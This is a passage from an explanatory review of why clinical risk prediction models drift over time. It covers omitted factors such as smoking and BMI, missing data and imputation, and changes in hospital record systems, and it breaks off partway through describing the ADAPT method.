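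Good ten-year calibration is weak evidence that PREDICT is accurate for patients taking drugs that are only a few years old. Verheul and colleagues point out that PREDICT does not yet account for CDK4/6 inhibitors, which doctors now add to hormone therapy for some ER-positive, HER2-negative tumours. If these drugs prevent many deaths, the predictions that currently fit best will need to change.

The order of treatment has also changed. PREDICT's developers excluded women who had chemotherapy before surgery. Vreven and colleagues report that the share of Dutch patients who have drug treatment first rose from 9% in 2005 to 51% in 2023. For these patients, the online tool advises doctors to enter the tumour's pre-treatment size, but Verheul and colleagues could not test this advice because the registries lacked that measurement. Women who still have surgery first are an increasingly selected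 group, so a model that fits them well may not fit women who have drug treatment first.

*PREDICT breast v4.0* (2025) describes a further update based on 172,208 women from across the UK. Predicted and actual breast cancer deaths differed by less than 5%, a slight improvement on version 3.1. The developers built the model on a random half of the women and tested it on the other half, so the test, like QRISK3's, covers the same years as the development data and can't detect drift.

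### Older women and deaths from other causes

In the Dutch comparison, both versions overestimated survival for most women over 75, and the update, version 3.1, usually did so by more. Wolbink and colleagues studied 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over who were diagnosed between 2005 and 2009. Version 3.1 predicted that 60.3% would be alive after ten years, but only 48.2% were. The O:E ratio for deaths was 1.30.

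Most of the error seems to come from other illnesses, which PREDICT does not use. Predicted survival was 63.9% and actual survival 61.8% among women with no other recorded illness, compared with 54.2% and 12.7% among those with five or more. The second group had only 97 women, and information on other illnesses was missing for half the cohort, but the gap widened steadily with each additional illness. Smoking status was also missing. When Wolbink and colleagues entered every woman as a smoker, which is certainly wrong, the overestimate shrank only from 12.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

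Version 2.2 may have done better for older women partly because it predicted too many deaths from causes other than breast cancer, which would have offset some of the effect of missing information about illness in these patients. In the English data, the excess at ten years was 19% and 34% in the two test groups. Version 3.0 instead predicted roughly 10% too few such deaths. In Sweden, however, version 3.1 was well calibrated for women over 70, so the size of the problem depends on the country.

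Overestimating survival can lead to overtreatment, because a woman likely to die of heart disease within a few years has less time to benefit from chemotherapy. In August 2026, Wolbink and colleagues reported that versions 4.0 and 4.1.1 were not yet publicly available and that neither accounts for other illnesses.

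## Lung cancer and other models built without smoking or body mass index

PREDICT Breast overestimated survival in older Dutch women largely because it did not account for their other illnesses. An omitted risk factor is a characteristic that is known to affect the outcome but that a model does not use. Smoking and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) are often omitted because many large medical databases record neither, and even some lung cancer models were built without data on smoking.

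### Three lung cancer models

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 5-Year Mortality in Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, trained a neural network on patients in South Korea's cancer registry diagnosed between 2014 and 2017. The registry recorded smoking, BMI, lung function, cancer stage and two tumour mutations, but did not routinely record PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide who should get immunotherapy. Its treatment records were too incomplete to use, so the model predicts average survival under the mix of treatments Korean patients received in those years. Lee and colleagues warn that its predicted death rates may be too high for patients treated today.

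Only 3,144 of the 8,664 patients had all the required data. Of these, 57.1% died within five years, compared with 68.7% of the excluded patients. The death rate for all patients was 64.5%, so if the model's average prediction stayed at 57.1% across the whole registry, the O:E ratio would be 1.13. The true ratio is probably closer to 1, because the excluded patients were about three years older and the model uses age. Still, excluding them makes predictions too low, while better treatment since 2017 makes them too high, and the registry data can't show which error is larger.

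Some of the 3,144 patients had no recorded smoking history, and Lee and colleagues entered them as people who had never smoked. The team also gave the healthiest score to patients with unknown performance status, a measure of how well they cope with daily life. A second version of the model kept "unknown" as a separate category and had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.865 compared with 0.879. The difference does not show that patients with missing data were healthy non-smokers, because the test set had only 465 patients and AUROC does not measure calibration. The team acknowledges that the recoding may make predicted survival too optimistic.

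The other two models use SEER, a group of American cancer registries. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (Çınar and Adalı, 2026) describes a model that predicts death within a year of diagnosis with lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer. Çınar and Adalı trained it on 87,281 patients from 2018 to 2021, and it had an AUROC of 0.840 when tested on 22,012 patients from 2022. Compared with flagging everyone whose cancer had spread to distant organs (stage IV), the model flagged 28 more patients per 1,000, of whom 21 died within the year. SEER has no data on smoking, performance status, other illnesses, tumour mutations or any treatment after the first course.

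Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-driven prognostic prediction model for composite small cell lung cancer*, built their model from data on 1,230 SEER patients with this rare, aggressive cancer. They list smoking history, specific chemotherapy regimens, targeted drugs and immunotherapy among the missing information, but still offer the model as an online tool. They suggest that doctors enter a patient's details with and without surgery to see how much an operation would help.

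Patients who had surgery died at less than half the rate of the others, after adjustment for stage and other recorded characteristics, but missing factors make this comparison unreliable. Surgeons tend to operate on people fit enough to recover, and SEER does not record fitness, so the tool's estimate of surgery's benefit includes some of the advantage of being healthy. SEER also combines "no" and "unknown" for some treatments, so the comparison group may include people who were treated.

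### Why registries and insurance claims lack these factors

Cancer registries exist mainly to count cancers and track survival. SEER staff copy a standard set of items, such as age, stage and first treatment, from medical records and pathology reports, and they learn of deaths partly through a national index. The Korean registry has more detail because it also surveys 10% of new lung cancer cases each year.

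Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies submit insurance claims to get paid, so the claims list diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. They often lack smoking status and body mass index because asking about smoking or weighing a patient usually isn't billed separately. *Development of predictive risk models for major adverse cardiovascular events* notes that insurers often don't have the laboratory results and medical records that other models use. Its models used only claims from people with type 2 diabetes and had c-statistics between 0.70 and 0.81.

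Linking claims to health records can fill some of the gaps. *Predictive models of adverse outcomes of overweight or obesity* (Turchin, Shubina and colleagues, 2026) used a linked American database and found 15.5 million adults with a BMI of 25 or more. The study excluded about 44% of them because they were over 80 or had no recorded sex or kidney function.

Linking records cannot supply a measurement that nobody took. In *Heterogeneous associations between smoking and a wide range of initial presentations*, Pujades-Rodriguez, George and colleagues (2014) combined English general practice records with hospital, heart attack and death records for 1.94 million people, but smoking status was still missing for 27% and a recent BMI for about 70%. In *Prediction of Five-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in People with Type 2 Diabetes*, Wan, Read and colleagues (2022) found a BMI in only 405 records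 from a Nanjing hospital cohort of 84,630 people, and left BMI out of their model.

### How an omitted factor causes drift

Suppose non-smokers have a 4% risk of some disease and smokers have a 10% risk. If 30% of people smoke, the average risk is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%

A model with no information on smoking or anything related to it predicts 5.8% for everyone. Its O:E ratio is exactly 1, but it overestimates the risk for non-smokers by nearly half and predicts little more than half of the actual risk for smokers.

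Now suppose smoking falls to 12% and nothing else changes.

| | 30% smoke | 12% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk for non-smokers | 4% | 4% |
| Actual risk for smokers | 10% | 10% |
| Actual average risk | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Predicted risk for everyone | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The model has drifted even though smoking is as dangerous as before and medical care has not changed. A model that included smoking would still be accurate for both groups.

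Recalibrating the intercept would lower the prediction to 4.7% for everyone. This would correct the average prediction and make predictions for non-smokers more accurate, but the error for smokers would grow from 4.2 to 5.3 percentage points. An accurate average after recalibration therefore doesn't show that a model includes all the factors it needs. *External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry* tested a score for bleeding risk in hospital patients and listed missing predictors among the possible causes of its poor calibration. Resetting the intercept made the average prediction match the observed bleeding rate, but it would have done so whatever the cause.

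The size of the drift depends on how much more common the omitted factor used to be and how strongly it affects risk. With RR for the risk in smokers divided by the risk in non-smokers, and p for the share of people who smoke:

O:E = [1 + p_new × (RR − 1)] / [1 + p_old × (RR − 1)]

In the example, RR is 2.5, and the formula gives 1.18 / 1.45, or 0.81.

Smoking has declined even more steeply in some countries. Park, Nam and colleagues (2013) report in *Individualized Risk Prediction Model for Lung Cancer in Korean Men* that the share of Korean men who smoked fell from 75.1% in 1992 to 43.1% in 2009. If smokers had three times the lung cancer risk of other men, a model built in 1992 without smoking would have an O:E ratio of 0.74 by 2009, other things being equal. But men who quit keep some of the excess risk. If the men who accounted for the fall still had 1.5 times the risk of a non-smoker,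 the ratio would be 0.81.

The share of disease caused by smoking also limits how much drift a decline in smoking can cause. Pujades-Rodriguez and colleagues estimated that current smoking accounted for 10.6% of cardiovascular disease in their English cohort. If all of that disease disappeared, a model without smoking would have an O:E ratio of about 0.89. For lung cancer, a standard formula applied to the case counts and relative rates in the Korean study gives a share of about 51%, so the ratio could fall to roughly 0.5. Both figures assume that smoking caused the whole difference in disease rates between smokers and non-smokers.

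These calculations are about who develops a disease, but smoking may matter less for predicting survival once a patient has lung cancer. Smoking contributed little to discrimination in Lee and colleagues' model, though they entered patients with an unknown smoking history as never-smokers, which may have hidden some of its effect.

### When other predictors stand in for smoking

Most models include some predictors that are more common in smokers, such as chronic lung disease. In the claims study, a diagnosis of chronic lung disease was one of the main predictors of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, perhaps partly because it identifies people who smoked.

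To see how this works, keep the same risks and suppose that 40% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have chronic lung disease. For simplicity, the lung disease itself has no effect on the outcome. When 30% of people smoke, smokers make up 77% of those with lung disease and 21% of those without it. A model that uses lung disease but not smoking predicts

with lung disease: 4% + 0.77 × 6% = 8.6%

without lung disease: 4% + 0.21 × 6% = 5.3%

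This is better than predicting 5.8% for everyone. But the predictions depend on how many people with lung disease smoke, which can also change. When smoking falls to 12%, smokers make up only 52% of people with lung disease, and the actual risk in this group falls from 8.6% to 7.1%. For people without lung disease, the actual risk falls from 5.3% to 4.5%.

Because lung disease has also become less common, the model's average prediction falls slightly, from 5.8% to 5.6%. The O:E ratio is 0.84, compared with 0.81 without the substitute. The substitute has prevented only a small part of the drift, and its weight is no longer correct.

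In general, a model without smoking predicts

risk(x) = [1 − p(x)] × risk(non-smoker, x) + p(x) × risk(smoker, x)

where x stands for the recorded predictors and p(x) is the share of smokers among people with those values. The prediction stays right on average for people with the same recorded values as long as p(x) and the two underlying risks stay the same. If older people still smoke as much as before but younger people have mostly stopped, the model will drift only for the young.

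High blood pressure and diabetes can serve as proxies for BMI because obesity helps to cause both. In 296,535 adults, *The impact of confounding on the associations of different adiposity measures* found that each standard deviation increase in BMI above 22 was associated with a 13% higher rate of cardiovascular disease. The association was slightly stronger without adjustment for blood pressure and diabetes. A model's other predictors may therefore already capture much of the information BMI carries about heart disease, although the small difference suggests that they do not capture all of it.

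The fact that a patient was tested can serve as a predictor, separately from the test result. Lung function was the second most useful group of predictors in the Korean survival model, well behind cancer stage. This group included whether the patient had been tested, which Lee and colleagues say may reflect how thorough the examination was or whether doctors were considering surgery. If hospitals started testing everyone, whether a patient had been tested would no longer help predict survival, even if patients' lungs had not changed.

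### How much accuracy is lost?

Several studies compare models with and without smoking or BMI. *Predicting cardiovascular disease risk using photoplethysmography and deep learning* (Weng, Baur and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 54,856 volunteers from UK Biobank, a British research database. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* (Jordan, Rathod-Mistry and colleagues, 2023) studied 374,917 patients whose general practitioners had found no cause for their chest pain.

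Three other studies added BMI or obesity to an existing set of predictors. *Comparative evaluation of relative fat mass and body mass index* followed older people in England to see who developed more than one heart or metabolic disease. *Association of adiposity indices with cardiometabolic multimorbidity among 101,973 Chinese adults* examined who already had more than one of these diseases. *Lower early mortality and risk prediction improvement of obesity* predicted death within 30 days of a blood clot in the lungs.

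| Study | Starting predictors | Added | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Age, smoking | BMI, exercise, blood sugar, age at starting to smoke | 0.861 → 0.864 |
| Pujades-Rodriguez and colleagues | Age, sex | Smoking | Rises by 0.016 |
| Weng and colleagues | Age, sex, smoking | BMI, blood pressure | 0.691 → 0.709 |
| Jordan and colleagues | Age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation | Smoking, BMI, diabetes and other conditions | 0.777 → 0.793 |
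| *Comparative evaluation of relative fat mass and body mass index* | Established factors, including smoking and blood pressure | BMI | 0.689 → 0.694 |
| *Association of adiposity indices with cardiometabolic multimorbidity among 101,973 chinese adults* | Mainly social and demographic factors | BMI | 0.750 → 0.773 |
| *Lower early mortality and risk prediction improvement of obesity* | A standard severity score | Obesity | 0.636 → 0.657 |

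All the gains are small. The two studies of combined heart and metabolic disease suggest that BMI adds more when a model has few other clinical predictors, which would make sense if blood pressure and similar measurements can substitute for BMI. The studies also differ in that one predicted future disease and the other identified existing disease.

Both models in the Korean comparison include smoking, so the comparison shows how little the other factors added but doesn't show how a model without smoking would perform. The c-statistics are high in large part because the age range is wide. Lung cancer was more than 120 times as common in men aged 75 to 80 as in those aged 30 to 34, while smoking at least a pack a day multiplied the rate by four.

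### A weak predictor can be an important cause

A risk factor can be important even if adding it to a model raises the c-statistic only slightly. In the invented example, smoking multiplies the risk by 2.5 and accounts for 31% of all cases when 30% of people smoke. Yet a model that uses only smoking has a c-statistic of 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Smoking status is a poor predictor of who will become ill because nearly half of the people who get the disease are non-smokers and most smokers never get it.

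In the English cohort, smokers had 2.3 times the rate of heart attacks and over five times the rate of peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. But adding smoking to a model with age and sex raised the c-statistic for cardiovascular disease by only 0.016. The relative rates matter far more than the c-statistic for a doctor advising a patient to stop smoking.

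A tiny change in the c-statistic can also accompany large changes in individual predictions. In the Korean lung cancer model, a man with a BMI below 18.5 has almost twice the predicted rate of a man of the same age and smoking habits with a BMI of 25 or more. A model with only age and smoking gives them the same prediction, although its c-statistic is only 0.003 lower. BMI may predict lung cancer without causing it, because undiagnosed cancer and heavy smoking can both make people thin, so gaining weight would not necessarily protect the thinner man.

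Reclassification measures how many patients' predictions change in a way that could affect their care. If doctors in the invented example treated everyone with a predicted risk above 7.5%, they would treat nobody using a model without smoking and 30% of people using a model with it. In UK Biobank, Weng and colleagues set the cut-offs so that every model correctly classed as low risk 63.7% of people without an event (a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease). The model with age, sex and smoking then identified 63.6% of the 1,451 people who had an event. Adding BMI and blood pressure raised this to 67.7%, or about 60 more people.

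Another common measure is the net reclassification index, which is the sum of two differences. For people with the disease, it takes the share whose predictions rose minus the share whose predictions fell. For people without the disease, it takes the share whose predictions fell minus the share whose predictions rose. A common form of the index counts every change in the right direction, even one too small to affect treatment, so the index can seem large beside the gain in the c-statistic. For BMI in the Chinese study, the index was 0.374 and the c-statistic rose by 0.023. A count of patients who cross a treatment threshold is easier to interpret.

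### Errors within groups of patients

Jordan and colleagues' simplest model, which left out smoking and BMI, predicted almost exactly the right number of cardiovascular events in the patients with chest pain, as did the models with more predictors. This agreement is expected when developers fit a model and check its average prediction on the same patients, and it doesn't show that the simplest model predicted smokers' risk accurately.

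When the team applied QRISK3, which includes smoking and BMI, to the same patients, about twice as many had an event as it predicted. Its c-statistic was 0.789, almost as high as the 0.793 of a new model with similar predictors. QRISK3 has no term for unexplained chest pain, which all these patients had. Omitting a factor that everyone in a group shares can make the predictions badly wrong without much effect on how the model ranks patients within the group. However, part of the gap between predicted and observed events arose because the study counted heart failure and several other conditions that QRISK3 does not predict.

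Wambua, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, tested QRISK3 in 567,667 British women who had recently been pregnant. Adding pregnancy complications and re-estimating the weights raised the c-statistic from 0.703 to 0.726. Calibration did not improve overall, but it did improve among women with a history of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), postnatal depression or premature birth.

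Researchers can check a model's calibration across levels of an omitted factor only if their test data include that factor. SEER does not record smoking, so researchers cannot use it alone to find out whether a lung cancer model is well calibrated for smokers.

### Partly recorded smoking and weight

Patient records often omit smoking status or give it inaccurately. Marston, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Smoker, ex-smoker or non-smoker?*, compared the records of 354,204 new patients at British general practices with a national health survey. Practices had recorded smoking status for 84% of these patients within a year of registration. Of those with a recorded status, 28% were recorded as smokers, compared with 21% in the survey.

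The records also undercounted former smokers, especially among older people. Marston and colleagues estimated that someone who registered in their forties would typically appear as a non-smoker if they had quit more than 22 years earlier. For many diseases this error may do little harm, because the risk declines after people quit. But Pujades-Rodriguez and colleagues found that some cardiovascular risks were still raised ten years after quitting.

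The simplest way to handle a missing value is to assume a typical one. Wambua and colleagues followed the method used when QRISK3 is run in practice, entering the 18% of women with no smoking record as non-smokers and filling in BMI by age and sex for the 24% with none recorded. Jordan and colleagues used the average BMI for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and the most common smoking category. Where most people don't smoke, using the most common category also treats everyone with no smoking record as a non-smoker.

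In the invented example, a patient with no smoking record would get a prediction of 4%. If 30% of such patients actually smoke, their average risk is 5.8% and the O:E ratio is 1.45. If only 10% smoke, the ratio is 1.15. Using the average risk of the patients with missing records would correct the total but still be wrong for each individual. Filling in an average BMI has a similar effect because it gives very heavy and very thin people the same value.

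Better recording of smoking can cause drift. Suppose 30% of people smoke, the risk is 10% for smokers and 4% for non-smokers, and practices record one in five smokers as non-smokers. A model fitted to these records predicts 10% for recorded smokers and 4.5% for recorded non-smokers, because some of the latter smoke. If practices later identify every smoker, the average prediction rises to 6.1% while the actual risk stays at 5.8%, an O:E ratio of 0.95. Smoking records became much more complete over time in the English data that Pate and colleagues used to study QRISK.

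### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation is a more careful way of filling gaps when developers build a model. The steps are:

1. Use patients with complete records to estimate how smoking relates to age, sex, blood pressure, other illnesses and whether the patient later had the outcome.
2. For each missing value, draw a plausible answer at random. A patient with an estimated 30% chance of smoking becomes a smoker in about three draws out of ten.
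3. Repeat this to create several completed datasets. Pujades-Rodriguez and colleagues made five, and Jordan and colleagues made 20 as a check on their main results.
4. Fit the prediction model to each dataset and average the weights.

The differences between datasets show how much uncertainty the missing values add. With W for the average squared standard error within a dataset, B for the variance of the weight between datasets and m for the number of datasets:

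total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

For example, five imputed datasets might give smoking weights of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.10. The combined weight is their mean, 0.65. The variance between the five weights, B, is 0.00625, so the total variance is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.00625 = 0.0175, and the standard error rises to 0.13. Filling in each missing value once and treating it as real data would have left the standard error at about 0.10.

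The usual version assumes that values are "missing at random", meaning that among patients who are alike in everything recorded, those with a missing smoking status are as likely to smoke as the others. Marston and colleagues found that, after adjustment for age, this assumption gave a smoking rate of 25%, still above the 21% in the survey. When they instead assumed that practices had recorded every smoker, so that anyone with a missing status was a former smoker or a non-smoker, the rate was 20%. The second assumption fits the survey better, but it might not hold in another country or for a different kind of record.

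Multiple imputation also needs some patients with a recorded value, so it cannot recover smoking from a registry that never collected it. The 405 BMI records in Nanjing would have been a weak basis for estimating the BMI of more than 84,000 people. Developers also use the patient's outcome to impute missing values, but a doctor using the finished model doesn't know the outcome yet, so the calculator needs a different rule. Often the best solution is for the doctor to ask the patient or weigh them.

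### Collecting the missing factor or finding a substitute

Recording smoking and weight for everyone would solve the problem for future models, but a model of ten-year risk would need ten years of new follow-up. Searching existing notes is faster. Wan and colleagues used software to extract smoking status from the text of medical records in Nanjing. They built a basic model without smoking or laboratory results, and an extended one with more predictors. The extended model had a c-statistic of 0.723 in Nanjing and 0.716 in Scotland. But 94% of the Nanjing patients had at least one missing predictor, so the model relied heavily on multiple imputation.

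Registries could also collect extra details from a sample of patients, as the Korean lung cancer survey does. This costs less than collecting them from everyone. The sample could show whether smoking had become less common among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Such a decline would be a sign of possible drift in a model that omits smoking.

Some substitutes are new measurements. Weng and colleagues used a sensor that shines light through the finger to record the shape of the pulse, which changes as arteries stiffen. A model with age, sex, smoking and the pulse signal had a c-statistic of 0.711, compared with 0.709 for one that used BMI and blood pressure in place of the signal. The pulse signal could help where clinics lack equipment, although the model still required smoking status. The study used one clinical device and British volunteers, so it doesn't show that a smartphone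 would work as well.

### Adding a relative risk from other research

Developers can also add smoking to an existing model without new data of their own, by using a relative risk from another study, much as PREDICT Breast does. To keep the average prediction unchanged, the developer splits each original prediction r into two:

risk for a non-smoker = r / [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

risk for a smoker = RR × risk for a non-smoker

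With an average risk (r) of 5.8%, a smoking prevalence (p) of 30% and a relative risk (RR) of 2.5, the formula gives the correct risks of 4% for non-smokers and 10% for smokers. The average predicted risk stays at 5.8% as long as 30% of people smoke, and it falls correctly when fewer do.

Here p must be the smoking rate in the development cohort. If a developer instead used today's rate of 12%, the formula would give 4.9% for non-smokers and 12.3% for smokers. Both are too high, because the calculation would preserve the outdated average risk.

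The share of smokers must also be the share among people with the patient's other characteristics. In the lung disease example, the original prediction was 8.6% for people with the disease, 77% of whom smoked. Using these numbers gives the correct risks of 4% for nonsmokers and 10% for smokers. Using the overall smoking rate of 30% gives about 6% and 15%, because the original prediction already included part of the effect of smoking and the developer has counted that part twice.

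A relative risk measured in one population may not apply in another. Park and colleagues cite studies in which Western smokers had 10 to 13 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, while the figure in Asia was as low as four. If the average risk is 1% and half of people smoke, a relative risk of 4 gives non-smokers a risk of 0.40%, and a relative risk of 12 gives them 0.15%. Both give the same average, so the O:E ratio for the whole population can't be used to tell which relative risk is right.

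When an outcome is common, multiplying by a relative risk can produce risks above 100%. If the average risk is 60%, 30% of people smoke and the relative risk is 2.5, smokers' calculated risk is 103%. Developers can avoid this by adding a fixed amount to smokers' log-odds and adjusting the intercept until the average predicted risk is 60%.

### Weight-loss drugs and the meaning of a recorded BMI

Even a routinely recorded factor such as BMI can change in meaning. Turchin and colleagues tested 12 models that use BMI to predict conditions such as diabetes, heart failure and knee replacement in 437,223 Americans with data from 2007 to 2023. Eleven of the models had c-statistics of 0.70 or more. The models do not include GLP-1 drugs, which many people now take to lose weight, or any weight loss after the first measurements. Turchin and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Eli Lilly,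 name both as limitations.

A person whose BMI has always been 29 and one whose BMI fell from 37 to 29 on a drug would get the same prediction if their other details matched, but the second person may still have a higher risk because of years of obesity. As a hypothetical example, the risk might be 8% for people who have always had a BMI of 29 and 11% for those who reached it with a drug. If the second group grew from almost nobody to a quarter of the people with that BMI, the average risk at that BMI would rise to 8.75%, and a model that predicted 8% would have an O:E ratio of 1.09. But if the drug also protected the heart in other ways, the model could overestimate risk instead.

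When people start a drug after the prediction, a model refitted to their records will underestimate the risk for someone who stays untreated, as happens when people start a statin during follow-up. Records of drug use and of each person's earlier weight would help developers separate these groups. Turchin and colleagues left changes in weight over time out of their models to reduce computation.

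## Hospital machine learning models: can training make them last longer?

The updating methods in the earlier cases correct a model after its predictions have become less accurate. Another approach is to train the model so that it loses accuracy more slowly. Researchers have mostly tried this with machine learning models that use hospitals' electronic health records. These models can have hundreds of predictors, many of which reflect what staff did as well as how ill the patient was.

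### How a model learns a hospital's habits

Hospital staff usually take blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A test ordered at three in the morning often means somebody was worried about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, the time of day a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does.

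Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain that ordinary training minimizes average prediction error, so it does not distinguish signs of illness from signs that staff have already noticed the illness. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of staff activity. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to the published performance of models with full records.

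The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also left out predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In a similar test, an updated version's AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues warn that leaving out later predictions also changes which patients are included, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much a model's performance depends on doctors' judgment.

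A model can legitimately use a doctor's order as a predictor if the order is in the record when the model runs. But its predictions depend on doctors continuing to order tests for the same reasons. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and doctors order a certain blood test for 60 of them and for 90 of the other 900. A model that uses only this order as a predictor gives tested patients a risk of 60/150, or 40%, and untested patients a risk of 40/850, or 4.7%. Now suppose the hospital changes its practice or its records, but the patients stay the same.

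| | Patients with a recorded test | Predicted to deteriorate | Actually deteriorate | O:E | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original practice | 150 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Hospital tests everyone on admission | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| New record system gives the test a new code | 0 | 47 | 100 | 2.1 | 0.50 |

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in what staff record, and when, while patients and their risks stay the same. Unlike a fall in baseline risk, this shift can destroy discrimination as well as calibration. In the last two rows, recalibrating the intercept would correct the average prediction, but every patient would still get the same prediction.

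### A change of record system in Boston

Much of the research on this problem uses MIMIC, a database open to researchers that holds intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The MIMIC-III version covers 2001 to 2012, and researchers were still training models on it in 2026. To protect privacy, its publishers shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, so users of the public version can't train a model on one year and test it on the next.

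Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to use the true years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. In 2008 the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to 220045.

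The team retrained each model every year on all earlier records, but records from before 2008 did not contain the new codes. To address this, they used expert knowledge to group 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes counted as heart rate. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC relative to 2003, the first test year. The last two models are neural networks that process measurements in sequence.

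| Model | Original codes | Grouped by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Automatically grouping codes by their descriptions helped some models but not others. The more complex models were no more durable, and with the original codes, most did not recover quickly even after their training data included records from the new system.

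This problem doesn't show up in tests that ignore dates. When Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years, as users of the public data must, the random forest with the original codes had an AUROC of 0.82. When they trained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones, its AUROC averaged 0.76. With grouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

The damage also depends on what the model predicts. D'Hondt, Ashby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, trained models on CareVue patients and tested them on MetaVision patients. The AUROC for acute kidney injury was 0.70, compared with 0.86 when the model was trained and tested on a mixture of both groups. The AUROCs for readmission to intensive care were only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than with the mixture. Some of the difference for kidney injury probably came from having fewer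 training patients, because the CareVue model trained on 58% of the stays and the mixed model on 80%, and the kidney injury model was still improving as the team added data.

In October 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9, a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10, which has about 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied this change using records from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC database. They merged the codes into a few dozen broad categories, but the years before and after the switch still formed two distinct clusters, and models that predicted death in hospital performed worse when trained on one period and tested on the other. Grouping codes therefore helps only to the extent that the groups mean the same thing in both systems.

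### Do testing habits stay useful?

Grouping codes doesn't stop a model from relying on when and how often staff take measurements. To test how well this information stays predictive over time, Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients from the MetaVision years. One version used measured values and their trends over 48 hours, and another added the timing and frequency of measurements.

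The added information raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 in 21,682 patients at the same hospital from 2013 onwards, but made no clear difference in 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals (0.819 without it and 0.818 with it). The same information did improve models trained on patients from many hospitals, both at hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. A wider range of habits in the training data may therefore make these predictors more reliable, although the two databases also differ in other ways.

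Pike then deleted three quarters of the measurements at random to imitate a hospital that measures less. The models that used the timing and frequency of measurements became worse than those that did not. Retraining them on similarly thinned records restored their advantage but made them less accurate on complete records. A model fitted to one pattern of measurement can lose accuracy when the pattern changes, even within the same hospital.

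### Early attempts at durable training

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found only 15 studies that had tried to protect clinical models against changes over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it. Discrimination declined in only 3 of the 12 that measured it, and all three used data from Beth Israel Deaconess. Two of the three examined the hospital's 2008 change of record system, so the evidence for falling discrimination came largely from one event at one hospital. Recalibration repaired calibration wherever researchers tried it but often did not improve discrimination.

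Most of these studies changed a model after conditions had shifted. In experiments published in 2022, the same group instead tried to prevent the loss of performance, using data from intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. The AUROC for predicting sepsis fell by up to 0.090 over that period. The group then trained models on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019, comparing ordinary training with domain generalization and domain adaptation. Domain generalization is designed to find relationships that hold in every period of the training data. Domain adaptation also uses the predictors of later patients, without their outcomes, to make the model handle data from old and new patients alike.

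Neither approach was reliably better than ordinary training on the same years. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) write in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* that such approaches had shown "little to no success". One possible reason is that a relationship can hold throughout the training years and still change afterwards.

Some later results are more favourable. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes models whose performance fell from October 2015 onward. Adding older records to the newer ones, with more weight on those most useful for current patients, raised the AUROC by about 17% over training on newer records alone. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of having more patients. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation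 in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained models on patients from 2012 to 2021 and tested them on later ones. Adaptation methods performed better than ordinary training, but the simplest was only minimally better.

### How ADAPT combines old and new models

As with the updating methods, a developer can train on the latest year of records, which may contain too few patients, or on all the years pooled, which include outdated relationships. A third option, called maximin, combines the yearly models so that the result performs acceptably even in its worst year, but this tends to make its predictions cautious in every year.

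Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a compromise called ADAPT. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year. Split the current year's patients into two random halves and fit a current model to the first half.
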